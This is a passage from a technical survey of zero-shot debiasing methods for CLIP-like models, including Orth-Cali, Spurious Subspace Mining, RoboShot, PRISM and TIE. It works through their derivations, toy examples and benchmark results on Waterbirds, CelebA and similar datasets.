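Write $D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_m d_md_m^\top$ for the average over the pairs. Setting the derivative with respect to $P$ to zero gives $2(P-P_0)+2\lambda PD=0$, or $P(I+\lambda D)=P_0$, and therefore

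$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda D)^{-1}.$$

The loss is strictly convex, so this is its only minimum. Nobody has to train anything; the user inverts one matrix per task.

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the pairs influence the result, which is plain projection at $\lambda=0$. For $\lambda>0$, the inverse matrix divides a prompt's component along each principal direction of $D$ by $1+\lambda s$, where $s$ is the mean squared difference between paired prompts in that direction. With the default $\lambda=1000$, the component shrinks by a factor of 11 if $s=0.01$, but only 1.1 if $s=0.0001$. Calibration therefore nearly removes the directions in which the background makes a clear difference and barely changes the rest.

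Subtracting paired prompts cancels whatever they share. In the toy example, "waterbird on water" at (0.6, 0.8) minus "waterbird on land" at (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0, 1.6), which has no bird component. The difference would still be (0, 1.6) if the word "waterbird" added another 0.8 of water to both prompts, which is the case where Ideal Words fails.

The class names in the pairs matter a great deal. When Chuang and colleagues paired prompts that named only the attribute, worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. Changing the background evidently doesn't move every prompt's embedding in the same direction. In *BendVLM*, Gerych, Zhang and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize projection because the direction from "male nurse" to "female nurse" may differ from the direction from "baby boy" to "baby girl", so a single direction for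 sex may suit neither.

### The original experiments

Chuang and colleagues tested two backbones in 2023. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Plain prompts | Orth-Proj | Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 39.6% / 77.3% | 48.1% / 83.6% | 74.0% / 78.7% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 45.3% / 84.4% | 61.4% / 86.4% (doubtful) | 68.8% / 84.5% |
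| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 75.9% / 82.3% | 61.4% / 86.4% | 82.2% / 84.4% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8% / 87.6% | 71.1% / 87.0% | 76.1% / 86.2% |

The doubtful cell repeats the ResNet-50 figures for CelebA exactly, which looks like a copying error. In *PRISM*, Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025) report a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for the same case, but this may also be an error because it equals the score for plain prompts. Plain projection clearly helped only on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, and it lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA with both backbones.

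The drop of 14.5 points on CelebA with ResNet-50 is surprising. Lost information about hair colour can't be the main cause, because the formula for $P^*$ shows that Orth-Cali applies $P_0$ last, so it can't restore anything that $P_0$ deletes, yet it reaches 82.2%. The problem must lie in what plain projection leaves behind. Perhaps it removes one part of a bias that another part had been offsetting. Average accuracy rose as worst-group accuracy fell, which would happen if the classifier predicted "not blond" more often, since 87% of the test images show people who aren't blond.

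Chuang and colleagues also tested calibration alone by replacing $P_0$ with the identity matrix. On CelebA it reached 81.6%, almost as high as the full method. They attribute this to sex being easy to describe in a prompt. On Waterbirds it reached only 55.6%, so the two steps work far better together on that dataset than either does alone.

They chose $\lambda=1000$ after seeing worst-group accuracy rise with $\lambda$, and choosing it this way requires labelled images. The choice probably made little difference, because raising $\lambda$ from 200 to 1000 increased the ResNet-50 scores by only 2.2 points on Waterbirds and 1.5 on CelebA. On Waterbirds it also lowered average accuracy by 2.1 points.

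A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy can make the method look better than it is. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, Orth-Cali's gap was 4.7 points, compared with 5.7 for Contrastive Adapter, a small network trained on the embeddings with class labels. But Contrastive Adapter had higher worst-group accuracy (83.7%) and higher average accuracy (89.4%) than Orth-Cali.

### Spurious Subspace Mining: projection without an attribute list

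Orth-Cali requires someone to know that the background is the spurious attribute. Ishizaki, Yamagami and colleagues (2024) try to remove this requirement in *Linear Calibration Approach to Knowledge-free Group Robust Classification*. They point out that projection requires only the subspace spanned by the spurious attribute's words, not the attribute's name. Their method, Spurious Subspace Mining, looks for that subspace in a large set of word embeddings.

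It begins by collecting $V$ words. In one version, a captioning network describes the training images and a keyword extractor picks words from the captions. In the other, CLIP compares nouns from Wikipedia with the training images and keeps those that match most often. The words are chosen to fit the images in both versions, although Ishizaki and colleagues call the vocabulary random. Both versions therefore need unlabelled images from the task, which Orth-Cali doesn't.

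The next step sorts the words into $K$ groups by sparse subspace clustering. This technique rebuilds each embedding as a weighted sum of as few of the others as possible, with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Words that help to rebuild one another go into the same group, and each group spans a candidate subspace $S_j$. With $c_1,\dots,c_C$ for the embeddings of the class prompts and $\Pi_j$ for the orthogonal projection onto $S_j$, the method picks the subspace closest to the class prompts on average:

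$$S^*=\arg\min_{S_j}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\|c_i-\Pi_jc_i\| .$$

The words in $S^*$ then replace the attribute list. Their embeddings form the columns of $A$, and the calibration uses pairs of prompts that combine a class with different words from $S^*$.

All the scores below are for ViT-L/14, with worst-group accuracy first and average accuracy second.

| Method | Auxiliary information | Waterbirds | CelebA |
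|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | none | 44.2% / 90.4% | 72.8% / 87.7% |
| Orth-Cali | attribute list | 67.1% / 83.6% | 76.1% / 86.2% |
| Spurious Subspace Mining, captions | unlabelled images, captioning network | 79.4% / 88.5% | 82.2% / 84.2% |
| Spurious Subspace Mining, Wikipedia | unlabelled images, list of nouns | 69.0% / 91.2% | 85.1% / 85.6% |

Both versions beat Orth-Cali without anyone naming the attribute. One reason may be that they delete more directions. For Waterbirds, the caption version sorts 40 words into two groups, averaging 20 each, whereas Chuang and colleagues wrote eight prompts. Calibration also matters much less for these versions. Leaving it out changed worst-group accuracy by between −2.8 and +2.0 points, which would make sense if the longer word list already covers most of the background.

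The rule for choosing the subspace is harder to justify. Ishizaki and colleagues reason that spurious words lie close to the class prompts because they accompany the classes. But a group of bird names would also lie close to "landbird" and "waterbird", and deleting it could remove the difference the classifier needs. The high averages on Waterbirds suggest this didn't happen there, although there were only two or three groups to choose from.

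The choice of $V$ and $K$ is another concern. Their values differ between the benchmarks and between the two versions, from 40 words in two groups to 200 words in seven, and Ishizaki and colleagues acknowledge that the results are somewhat sensitive to both. A user without group labels would have no obvious way to choose them.

### Does editing only the text break its match with the images?

CLIP was trained to align text embeddings with image embeddings. Lu and colleagues argue that changing only the text embeddings risks disrupting this alignment, and Molahasani and colleagues raise the same objection.

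Put so broadly, it can't be right about projection. For any matrix $P$,

$$\langle h,Pw\rangle=\langle P^\top h,w\rangle ,$$

so multiplying the prompts by $P$ gives exactly the same scores as leaving them alone and multiplying every image embedding by $P^\top$. With orthogonal projection, even editing both sides makes no difference: $P_0$ is symmetric and applying it twice is the same as applying it once, so $\langle P_0h,P_0w\rangle=\langle h,P_0w\rangle$. A simple variant that Molahasani and colleagues propose, PRISM-mini, projects images and prompts alike, but for a given set of spurious words it ranks the classes just as projecting the prompts would, apart from any rescaling of the prompts.

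Projection may still fail because the deleted directions come from text, and a change of background may move the image embeddings in some other direction. In the toy example, suppose that a land background also lowered an image's first coordinate by 0.7. The waterbird on land would then be at (−0.1, −0.8) and score −0.06 with the projected prompt (0.6, 0), so CLIP would misclassify it even though the prompt no longer contains anything that the text encoder associates with water.

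Gerych and colleagues state as a lemma that making a prompt's embedding orthogonal to the attribute's text embeddings does not, in general, make it equally similar to images with each value of the attribute. In their example with the prompt "doctor", projection only reduced the difference between its average distances to images of men and of women from 0.10 to 0.05.

They also ran image searches for words such as "delinquent" and "terrorist", and measured how far the mix of men and women in the results differed from the mix in the dataset. On CelebA with the ViT-B/16 backbone, Orth-Proj reduced this measure from 0.436 to 0.106. On FairFace, another set of face photographs, Orth-Proj increased it from 0.133 to 0.340 with the same backbone, and Orth-Cali increased it to 0.426. With ViT-L/14, both methods reduced it on FairFace. Image search is a different task from classification, but in these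 tests projecting the text sometimes made a bias worse, and the outcome depended on the backbone.

Lu and colleagues found a similarly uneven pattern when they ran Orth-Cali on all five classification benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Model | Worst group, plain | Worst group, Orth-Cali | Average, plain | Average, Orth-Cali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% | 58.56% | 83.72% | 86.31% |
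| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% | 54.99% | 68.48% | 69.19% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 35.36% | 64.80% | 80.64% | 84.47% |
| Waterbirds | ALIGN | 47.50% | 28.35% | 69.83% | 58.73% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% | 77.69% | 81.20% | 81.39% |
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% | 77.92% | 84.27% | 82.31% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 69.69% | 69.13% | 81.58% | 76.47% |
| ISIC | BiomedCLIP | 42.21% | 21.43% | 70.21% | 72.54% |
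| COVID-19 | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% | 44.83% | 61.81% | 51.72% |
| FMoW | ViT-L/14 | 18.06% | 19.45% | 26.02% | 26.11% |

On ISIC, Orth-Cali halved worst-group accuracy. But on Waterbirds with ResNet-50, it reached 64.80%, the best result of any method tested and 12 points above the paper's own method, even when that method had the true spurious labels.

Their explanation is that editing only the text introduces "randomness", which sometimes helps, and a misalignment with the images, which sometimes hurts a great deal. By "randomness" they seem to mean that nobody can predict the effect on a new model or dataset, not that results vary between runs, because they describe all their results as deterministic. This fits the table, but it would fit almost any set of results. They don't measure the misalignment, so it remains a hypothesis. It is also hard to reconcile with the ResNet-50 result. They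 suggest that their own method does poorly there because the text and image directions for the background disagree, but Orth-Cali also takes its directions from text and does best.

Prompt wording may explain part of the pattern. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, Orth-Cali scored 54.99% with spurious prompts of the form "a photo with a water background", 64.08% with the bare attribute names and 67.14% with "A photo with a spurious feature" before the name. The encoders were the same each time, so a general mismatch between them can't explain the 12-point spread. On ISIC the spurious prompts were "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch", which differ by one short word and may give a poor estimate of the direction. They still have some use, since Lu and colleagues' own method raised worst-group accuracy to 61.11% with them and no spurious labels.

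Evidence from other work is indirect. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), debiasing only CLIP's image encoder eliminated the gender gap in one test, while debiasing only the text encoder left a gap of 0.052. For PaliGemma2, another vision-language model, text was the main source of bias. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that moving the average image and text embeddings progressively closer eventually lowered zero-shot accuracy across ten datasets, so the distance between the two sets of embeddings is a poor measure of how well they match for classification. A more relevant measurement would be the angle between the background direction in the text embeddings and the average shift between image embeddings of the same kind of bird on land and on water. Waterbirds records every image's background, so this angle could be measured for each backbone to see whether Orth-Cali helps most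 where the angle is smallest.

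## Asking a language model which features are spurious

Orth-Proj and Orth-Cali need a handwritten list of spurious attributes, and Spurious Subspace Mining replaces the list with images from the task. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about waterbirds and where people see them, so it may be able to name the likely spurious backgrounds from the class names alone. RoboShot and PRISM both rely on this. They then edit CLIP's embeddings much as orthogonal projection does, so the main new questions are which features the language model suggests and how reliable those suggestions are.

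### RoboShot: turning answers into directions

Adila, Shin and colleagues presented RoboShot in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, published at the ICLR conference in 2024. For each task they asked ChatGPT to list the "biased/spurious differences" between the classes and, separately, the "true visual differences". The answers come in pairs. For Waterbirds, a spurious pair is "water background" and "land background", and a true pair is "short beak" and "long beak". With $g$ for the text encoder and $s_1,s_2$ for the two phrases, each pair gives a direction:

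$$v=\frac{g(s_1)-g(s_2)}{\|g(s_1)-g(s_2)\|}.$$

As in Orth-Cali, the subtraction cancels whatever the phrases share. Spurious pairs give harmful directions $v$ and true pairs give helpful directions $u$. A standard matrix decomposition then makes the directions within each set orthogonal to one another. RoboShot takes an image embedding $h$, removes its component along each harmful direction and doubles its component along each helpful one:

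$$h\leftarrow h-\frac{\langle h,v\rangle}{\langle v,v\rangle}v,\qquad h\leftarrow h+\frac{\langle h,u\rangle}{\langle u,u\rangle}u .$$

The removal step, known as vector rejection, is orthogonal projection applied one direction at a time. In the toy example, rejecting the background direction (0, 1) corrects the answer for the waterbird on land, just as projecting the prompts did. Doubling the bird component without any rejection would also correct it, but narrowly, since the image moves from (0.6, −0.8) to (1.2, −0.8) and scores 0.72 − 0.64 = +0.08.

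RoboShot edits the image embeddings, but its steps are linear, so an equivalent edit to the prompt embeddings would produce the same answers. It therefore shares the main weakness of text projection, which is that text and image directions may not match.

Making the directions orthogonal matters most when there are many classes. RoboShot pairs up the answers for every two classes, so having many classes produces many similar directions, and without orthogonalization it would repeatedly double nearly the same component. Skipping orthogonalization cut worst-group accuracy from 86.3% to 33.0% on PACS with ViT-B/32, but raised it from 54.4% to 62.5% on Waterbirds, which has only two classes.

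### How accurate a suggestion has to be

Suppose the language model lists swimming as a spurious trait of waterbirds. The resulting direction might encode both the type of bird and the water, say (0.6, 0.8). Its inner product with the waterbird on land is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so rejection moves the image to

$$(0.6,\,-0.8)+0.28\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.768,\,-0.576).$$

The score for "waterbird" is now 0.768 × 0.6 − 0.576 × 0.8 = 0, and so is the score for "landbird". The suggested direction is the one that separates the two class prompts, so rejecting it removes everything the classifier uses. Every image in the toy example would score 0 for both classes, including those that CLIP previously classified correctly.

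The classifier still gets all four toy images right if the suggested direction is within about 37 degrees of the true background direction. The tangent of that angle is the ratio of the bird component to the background component in the embeddings (0.6/0.8), so the suggestion must be more accurate when the background component is larger relative to the bird component.

Adila and colleagues' theory treats an embedding as a weighted sum of $k$ orthonormal concepts, some harmful, some helpful and the rest irrelevant. A suggested direction has weight $\gamma$ on its target concept and random weights, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, on the others. If $\alpha_s$ is the image's weight on harmful concept $s$, its expected weight $\mathbb E A_s$ after rejection satisfies

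$$|\mathbb E A_s|\le|\alpha_s|\left[\frac{(k-1)\sigma^2}{\gamma_s^2+(k-1)\sigma^2}+\sum_{t\ne s}\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma_t^2}\right],$$

where the sum runs over the other harmful suggestions. A perfect suggestion removes the harmful concept entirely. If the total noise $(k-1)\sigma^2$ is as large as $\gamma_s^2$, half of it or more may remain. For a helpful concept, the theory says that RoboShot multiplies the expected weight by at least $1+\gamma^2/(\gamma^2+(k-1)\sigma^2)$, which is 2 for a perfect suggestion. RoboShot corrects an error when these changes let the helpful concepts outweigh the harmful ones in the score. On synthetic data it worked well with noise of up to 10–20% of the signal.

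The bound for helpful concepts is slightly too generous. A noisy harmful direction also deletes a little of each helpful concept, but this term drops out of the published proof because it is given the harmful concept's weight instead of the helpful concept's. The amount deleted is small if the language model's suggestions are good. A more serious limitation is the assumption that errors are random and average to zero. If a language model wrongly lists swimming as a spurious trait, the error points towards the class, and the theory doesn't cover that case.

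### What RoboShot achieved

The 2024 results compare worst-group accuracy before and after RoboShot on four models. Two of them, the CLIP-like models ALIGN and AltCLIP, also appear in the tests of SAGE.

| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9% → 54.4% | 27.3% → 45.2% | 50.3% → 41.0% | 35.8% → 54.8% |
| CelebA | 72.7% → 80.5% | 74.3% → 82.6% | 77.2% → 83.4% | 79.7% → 77.2% |
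| PACS | 82.1% → 86.3% | 79.8% → 83.9% | 77.1% → 73.8% | 82.6% → 89.5% |
| VLCS | 20.5% → 33.0% | 4.2% → 12.6% | 33.0% → 39.8% | 24.7% → 25.0% |

On a set of chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 28.9% to 41.6%. Overall, worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of 17 cases, and the average change was a gain of 7.4 points, including the three losses. The abstract reports a much higher figure, 15.98% across nine image and text datasets, which must come from a different way of averaging. Some gains came with a drop in average accuracy. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it fell from 88.7% to 79.9%, because rejection removes the help that a matching background gives in classifying ordinary images.

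On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, rejection alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 50.4%, whereas amplification alone reached only 30.2%. Beak lengths and similar traits are apparently hard for CLIP to detect, or hard for a language model to describe in words that CLIP can use. With ALIGN, however, amplification alone raised worst-group accuracy to 56.4%, and rejection alone lowered it to 41.6%. Adila and colleagues found that ALIGN's text encoder places the harmful and helpful suggestions so close together that they are hard to tell apart. This is the (0.6, 0.8) problem again, but here the cause may be the encoder rather than the suggestion.

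One small experiment suggests that naming the right attribute isn't enough. It used "land" and "water" as the harmful terms for Waterbirds instead of a language model's guess. Rejecting the direction these terms define raised worst-group accuracy only from 29.6% to 31.5%. Asking a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaging their embeddings raised it to 55.1%, but average accuracy dropped from 87.1% to 78.8%. So a language model may help by supplying related words even when the user already knows the attribute.

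### Label-free adaptation

The same paper offers a variant for users who also have images. It learns a matrix $\Pi$ that replaces RoboShot's fixed edit, starting from the matrix that best reproduces that edit on the training images. With $S$ harmful and $R$ helpful directions, training lowers

$$\frac1S\sum_{j=1}^{S}\langle\Pi h,v_j\rangle-\frac1R\sum_{k=1}^{R}\langle\Pi h,u_k\rangle ,$$

averaged over unlabelled training images. The name "label-free adaptation" describes only this step. To choose the final matrix, Adila and colleagues measured performance on labelled validation images, using either 100 of them or the full validation set. These labels are essential, because the loss is linear in $\Pi$ and has no minimum. Training could lower it forever by making $\Pi$ larger, so something else has to decide when to stop.

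| Dataset (ViT-B/32, worst group) | RoboShot | Adapted, 100 labelled images | Adapted, full validation set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 54.5% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CelebA | 80.5% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| PACS | 79.7% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| VLCS | 25.0% | 37.4% | 36.5% |

The adapted scores are means over five runs. On VLCS the standard deviation across runs was three to five points, but the gain is still clear. On Waterbirds, where the spurious attribute is strongest, adaptation made no real difference.

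### PRISM: learning a projection from invented scenes

Molahasani and colleagues use the language model more heavily. They ask it for attributes that might bias CLIP on the given classes, and then for scene descriptions with one slot for the class and one for the attribute. Filling the slots in every combination gives sentences about waterbirds on land as well as waterbirds on water, so the text includes plenty of examples of groups that are rare in photographs. PRISM learns its projection from these sentences, without any images.

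Let $t_{a,y}$ be the embedding of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$ after multiplication by the matrix $P$ that PRISM is learning. Apart from constant factors, the loss is

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a\ne a'}\bigl(1-\langle t_{a,y},t_{a',y}\rangle\bigr)+\sum_{a}\sum_{y\ne y'}\max\{0,\ \langle t_{a,y},t_{a,y'}\rangle-m\}.$$

The left-hand sum is small when descriptions of the same class have similar embeddings whatever the background. This sum alone would allow $P$ to map every sentence to the same vector, which would make classification impossible. The right-hand sum prevents this by penalising descriptions of different classes on the same background if their similarity exceeds the margin $m$.

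In the toy example, "waterbird on water" at (0.6, 0.8) and "waterbird on land" at (0.6, −0.8) have an inner product of −0.28, so this pair adds 1.28 to the loss. A matrix that sets the background coordinate to 0 and stretches the bird coordinate to length 1 sends both sentences to (1, 0), so the pair adds nothing. Landbird sentences go to (−1, 0), so their inner product with waterbird sentences is −1, far below any reasonable margin.

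The best margin on both Waterbirds and CelebA was 0.6. CLIP's text embeddings usually have a similarity of about 0.8 to one another, so this setting makes $P$ move the classes well apart. Using too few or too many descriptions also worsened results. Finding the best margin or number of descriptions requires group labels.

PRISM multiplies both image and prompt embeddings by $P$. Editing the prompt embeddings alone could again give the same scores, so PRISM differs from Orth-Cali in how it finds $P$. PRISM-mini is even simpler because it puts the embeddings of the language model's attributes into the projection formula that Orth-Proj uses.

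Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Plain prompts | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 36.4% / 89.3% | 69.5% / 92.6% | 84.2% / 93.6% |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 38.3% / 92.8% | 62.0% / 91.7% | 70.2% / 91.9% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 72.8% / 87.6% | 82.6% / 84.4% | 84.0% / 86.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 75.8% / 82.4% | 70.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 89.0% |

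The 84.2% on Waterbirds is far above the original scores of RoboShot (45.2%) and Orth-Cali (68.8%) on the same backbone. With ResNet-50, Orth-Cali scores higher than PRISM (74.0% versus 70.2%), but its average accuracy is much lower.

Comparing PRISM-mini with Orth-Proj is the most direct way to compare a language model's list of spurious features with a handwritten one, since the two methods differ in little else. PRISM-mini scored higher in all four cases, by 9 to 14 points wherever the Orth-Proj figure is reliable. These differences are approximate because the baselines came from another paper with somewhat different starting scores, but they give no reason to think that a person writes better lists for these two benchmarks.

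This approach depends on bias in text resembling bias in images. When Molahasani and colleagues had CLIP classify written scenes as if they were photographs, worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, close to the 38.3% for real images with ResNet-50. The results for the other groups were less similar. CLIP was right on 100% and 96.8% of the sentences in the two groups where bird and background agreed, and on 33.1% and 41.9% in the two where they didn't. For photographs, accuracy was only 59.8% in one of the matching groups and 87.6% in one of the mismatched groups. The background affects accuracy in both, but photographs have some other source of error that the sentences don't reproduce.

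### The choice of language model

Adila and colleagues repeated their ViT-B/32 experiments with three weaker language models. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Plain prompts | ChatGPT | GPT-2 | Flan-T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9% | 54.4% | 39.9% | 32.4% | 36.5% |
| CelebA | 72.7% | 80.5% | 74.1% | 68.2% | 82.0% |
| PACS | 82.1% | 86.3% | 74.0% | 80.3% | 71.9% |
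| VLCS | 20.5% | 33.0% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |

The RoboShot paper states that the method still beats plain prompts with the weaker language models, but in its own results worst-group accuracy fell in five of the twelve cases and didn't change in a sixth. The questions were also worded differently for GPT-2 and Flan-T5, which only completed phrases such as "[class] typically", so the models' knowledge may not fully explain the results.

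PRISM's results depend even more on the choice of language model. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini, 77.9% with o1, 68.3% with a small DeepSeek model and 58.9% with a Llama model. The last two are below the 72.8% achieved with plain prompts. Molahasani and colleagues conclude that more capable language models work better, but o1, a model built for reasoning, did worse than GPT-4o mini. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much stronger ones exist now, so the poor results may be out of date. However, a user without labelled images still cannot tell whether a model's list of spurious features will give 84% accuracy or 59%.

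### Missing and invented attributes

A list of spurious features can omit some. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of city and country cars. Its spurious attributes are the background and an added object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. They also reran the methods on BAR, where six human actions are correlated with typical places, and on BFFHQ, where the task is to judge age from a face and the spurious attribute is demographic. The table gives worst-group accuracy for zero-shot classification. For UrbanCars, it covers only cars whose background and added object are both unusual for their class.

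| Benchmark | Plain prompts | RoboShot | PRISM-mini | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanCars | 0.00% | 0.00% | 6.45% | 1.61% |
| BAR | 74.65% | 0.00% | 74.65% | 76.06% |
| BFFHQ | 37.60% | 2.80% | 39.20% | 87.60% |
| Waterbirds | 39.60% | 41.90% | 53.43% | 67.91% |

PRISM worked very well on BFFHQ but hardly at all on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars scores are consistent with a group of 62 images, in which case PRISM's gain would be one image. Its 67.91% on Waterbirds is 16 points below the original result, though the backbone was a higher-resolution version of ViT-L/14. Mertia and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but they say they tuned every competing method and reported its best configuration.

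To test whether the lists were at fault on UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues replaced the language model's suggestions with descriptions that named both true attributes. This raised PRISM from 1.61% to 30.65% and PRISM-mini from 6.45% to 9.68%, so the lists were a large part of PRISM's problem. They think the language model missed the added object because it had no counterpart in the real world, but this is not entirely convincing, since hydrants do stand in cities and cows in the country. The correct descriptions also raised PRISM's accuracy on cars with an unusual background from 6.45% to 33.06%, which suggests that the original lists didn't deal with the background properly either.

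Even with the correct attributes, most of these cars were misclassified. A mismatch between text and image directions would explain PRISM-mini's 9.68% better than the overlap that Mertia and colleagues point out between the text directions for background and object. Those two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other. But overlap can't explain PRISM-mini's result, because its formula removes every direction that the listed attributes span, however much they overlap.

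Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) report in *WRING Out The Bias* that projection reduces CLIP's bias for the listed concepts but can amplify shortcuts based on unlisted ones. If so, projecting with an incomplete list may be worse than not projecting at all.

Language models also make the opposite mistake of listing spurious features as true ones when they describe what a class looks like. *Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) removed such features from the descriptions used by DCLIP, which adds language-model descriptions to the prompts. Overall accuracy fell from 63.23% to 62.49%. Plain CLIP scored 62.07%, so nearly two thirds of DCLIP's small advantage came from spurious features. RoboShot would amplify these features if they appeared in its helpful list, and this might raise average accuracy, which would hide the mistake.

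RoboShot and PRISM have the advantage of querying the language model once per task rather than once per image. They also need no images, which may matter for private medical data. Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) object in *SEM* that PRISM has to train a new projection for every task and bias, but this training takes only a single pass over some sentences. The lack of images is a more serious drawback, because the procedure cannot detect when a suggested attribute is absent from the images or when the language model has left out an important one.

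Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) reverse the order in *MAVias*. An image-tagging network first lists what each training picture contains, and GPT-4o then judges which tags are irrelevant to the class. The tags for one UrbanCars picture include "forest" and "hydrant", so GPT-4o can pick the spurious attributes from a list instead of guessing them. MAVias uses the tags to train a new classifier with class labels, so we can infer little about zero-shot CLIP from its accuracy. But the tagging step needs only unlabelled images, and the words it finds could equally well be used in PRISM-mini's projection.

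## Shifting image embeddings according to their spurious attribute

Projection makes the same edit to every image embedding, so if the deleted direction partly encodes the bird, the classifier also loses information about the bird. Lu and colleagues propose TIE (text prompt-based image embedding translation), which adds a fixed vector to each image embedding instead of deleting a direction. TIE chooses the vector according to the image's spurious attribute, so embeddings of birds on land move one way and those of birds on water move the other.

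Images with different backgrounds need different shifts. In the toy example, adding the same vector to every embedding adds the same number to every "waterbird" score. The waterbird on land scores −0.28 and the landbird on water scores +0.28, so no single number can make the first score positive and the second negative. Adding 0.64 to the scores of land images and subtracting 0.64 from the scores of water images does both.

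In general, if TIE subtracts $\lambda_a v_a$ from every image with attribute value $a$, the score for class $k$ becomes

$$\langle h-\lambda_a v_a,\,w_k\rangle=\langle h,w_k\rangle-\lambda_a\langle v_a,w_k\rangle .$$

The last term depends on the attribute and the class but not on the individual image. With two classes, TIE therefore amounts to setting a separate decision threshold for each background. It doesn't change how CLIP ranks land photographs by their similarity to a waterbird. If the scores of waterbirds and landbirds on land overlap, TIE can at best optimize the threshold, but it can't remove the overlap.

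### The theorem behind the shift

Lu and colleagues derive the shift from a simple model. The class $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each take the value 1 or −1, and an image embedding consists of a spurious coordinate, a core coordinate and noise:

$$h_a\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma_a^2),\qquad h_{\text{core}}\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma_{\text{core}}^2),\qquad h_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

A fixed vector $w$, which stands for the class prompts, assigns an image to class 1 if $\langle w,h\rangle$ is positive. Within a group with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this score follows a normal distribution with mean $w^\top\mu$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma w$. The group's accuracy is the probability that the score has the right sign:

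$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{y\,w^\top\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This is their lemma, which they write with error functions.

Suppose $w$ gives the background a weight of 0.8 and the bird a weight of 0.6, and every coordinate has variance 1. When bird and background agree, the mean score is 1.4 toward the correct class, so accuracy is 91.9%. When they disagree, the mean score is 0.2 toward the wrong class, and accuracy drops to 42.1%.

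According to the theorem, if each background may have its own shift, the sum of the four group accuracies is largest when each shift is minus that background's mean spurious component, $v_a^*=(-a,0,\dots,0)$. In the example, all four groups then have an accuracy of 72.6%, compared with an average of 67.0% before the shift.

The proof takes one background at a time. The shift $v$ affects accuracy only through the number $s=w^\top v$, which it adds to every score. With $m_+$ and $m_-$ for the mean scores of the two classes and $\sigma$ for their common standard deviation, the sum of the two accuracies is

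$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_++s}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m_-+s}{\sigma}\right).$$

The sum's derivative is zero only where the two normal densities are equal, at $s=-(m_++m_-)/2$, which puts the threshold halfway between the classes. The second derivative is negative there, and the sum falls to 1 as $s$ goes to plus or minus infinity, so the point is the global maximum. In the model, the midpoint between the classes on background $a$ equals the background's contribution to the score. Lu and colleagues maximise the sum, but the same shift also maximises worst-group accuracy, because increasing $s$ raises one class's accuracy and lowers the other's, and the two are equal at this point.

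Only $w^\top v$ matters, so for given prompts many other shifts do as well as one along the spurious direction, which the abstract presents as optimal. With weights of 0.8 on the background and 0.6 on the bird, moving an image by 1 along the background coordinate has the same effect as moving it by 4/3 along the bird coordinate. Unlike these other shifts, a shift along the spurious direction remains optimal when the user changes the prompts, as long as the new prompts give the core feature a positive weight.

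The model is also limited to two classes and two attribute values, so it doesn't cover FMoW's 62 classes and five regions. In the model, the background has the same effect whichever bird is present, and the images vary equally in all four groups. The core coordinate is centred on zero, which rules out a general preference for the answer "landbird". If CLIP had such a preference, removing the mean background component alone would leave the threshold in the wrong place, and the best shift would have to correct for the preference too.

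A result from a different problem supports the same kind of edit. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, looked for the smallest change to a set of embeddings that stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept, given the true label of each example. For a concept with two equally common values, this change moves each set of examples towards the other by half the difference between their means. In the toy example, with both birds equally common on each background, the water and land means differ by (0, 1.6), so each image moves by 0.8 along the background coordinate. The result extends *LEACE* (2023), which needs labels to fit the edit but not to apply it.

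EleutherAI measures the direction from labelled examples, whereas TIE derives it from text. The measured direction can be wrong when class and background are correlated. If 95% of the toy birds appear on their usual background, the mean embeddings for the two backgrounds also differ in bird type, and the shift moves the landbird on land to (−0.06, 0), which removes almost all the information about the bird. A direction derived from text avoids this problem but may not match the images.

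EleutherAI also warns that the shift depends on the label and can leave information about the label in the data. In preliminary experiments, deep networks trained on the shifted data often detected the concept better than networks trained on the original data. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, which involves no training, but training another network on TIE's output would be risky.

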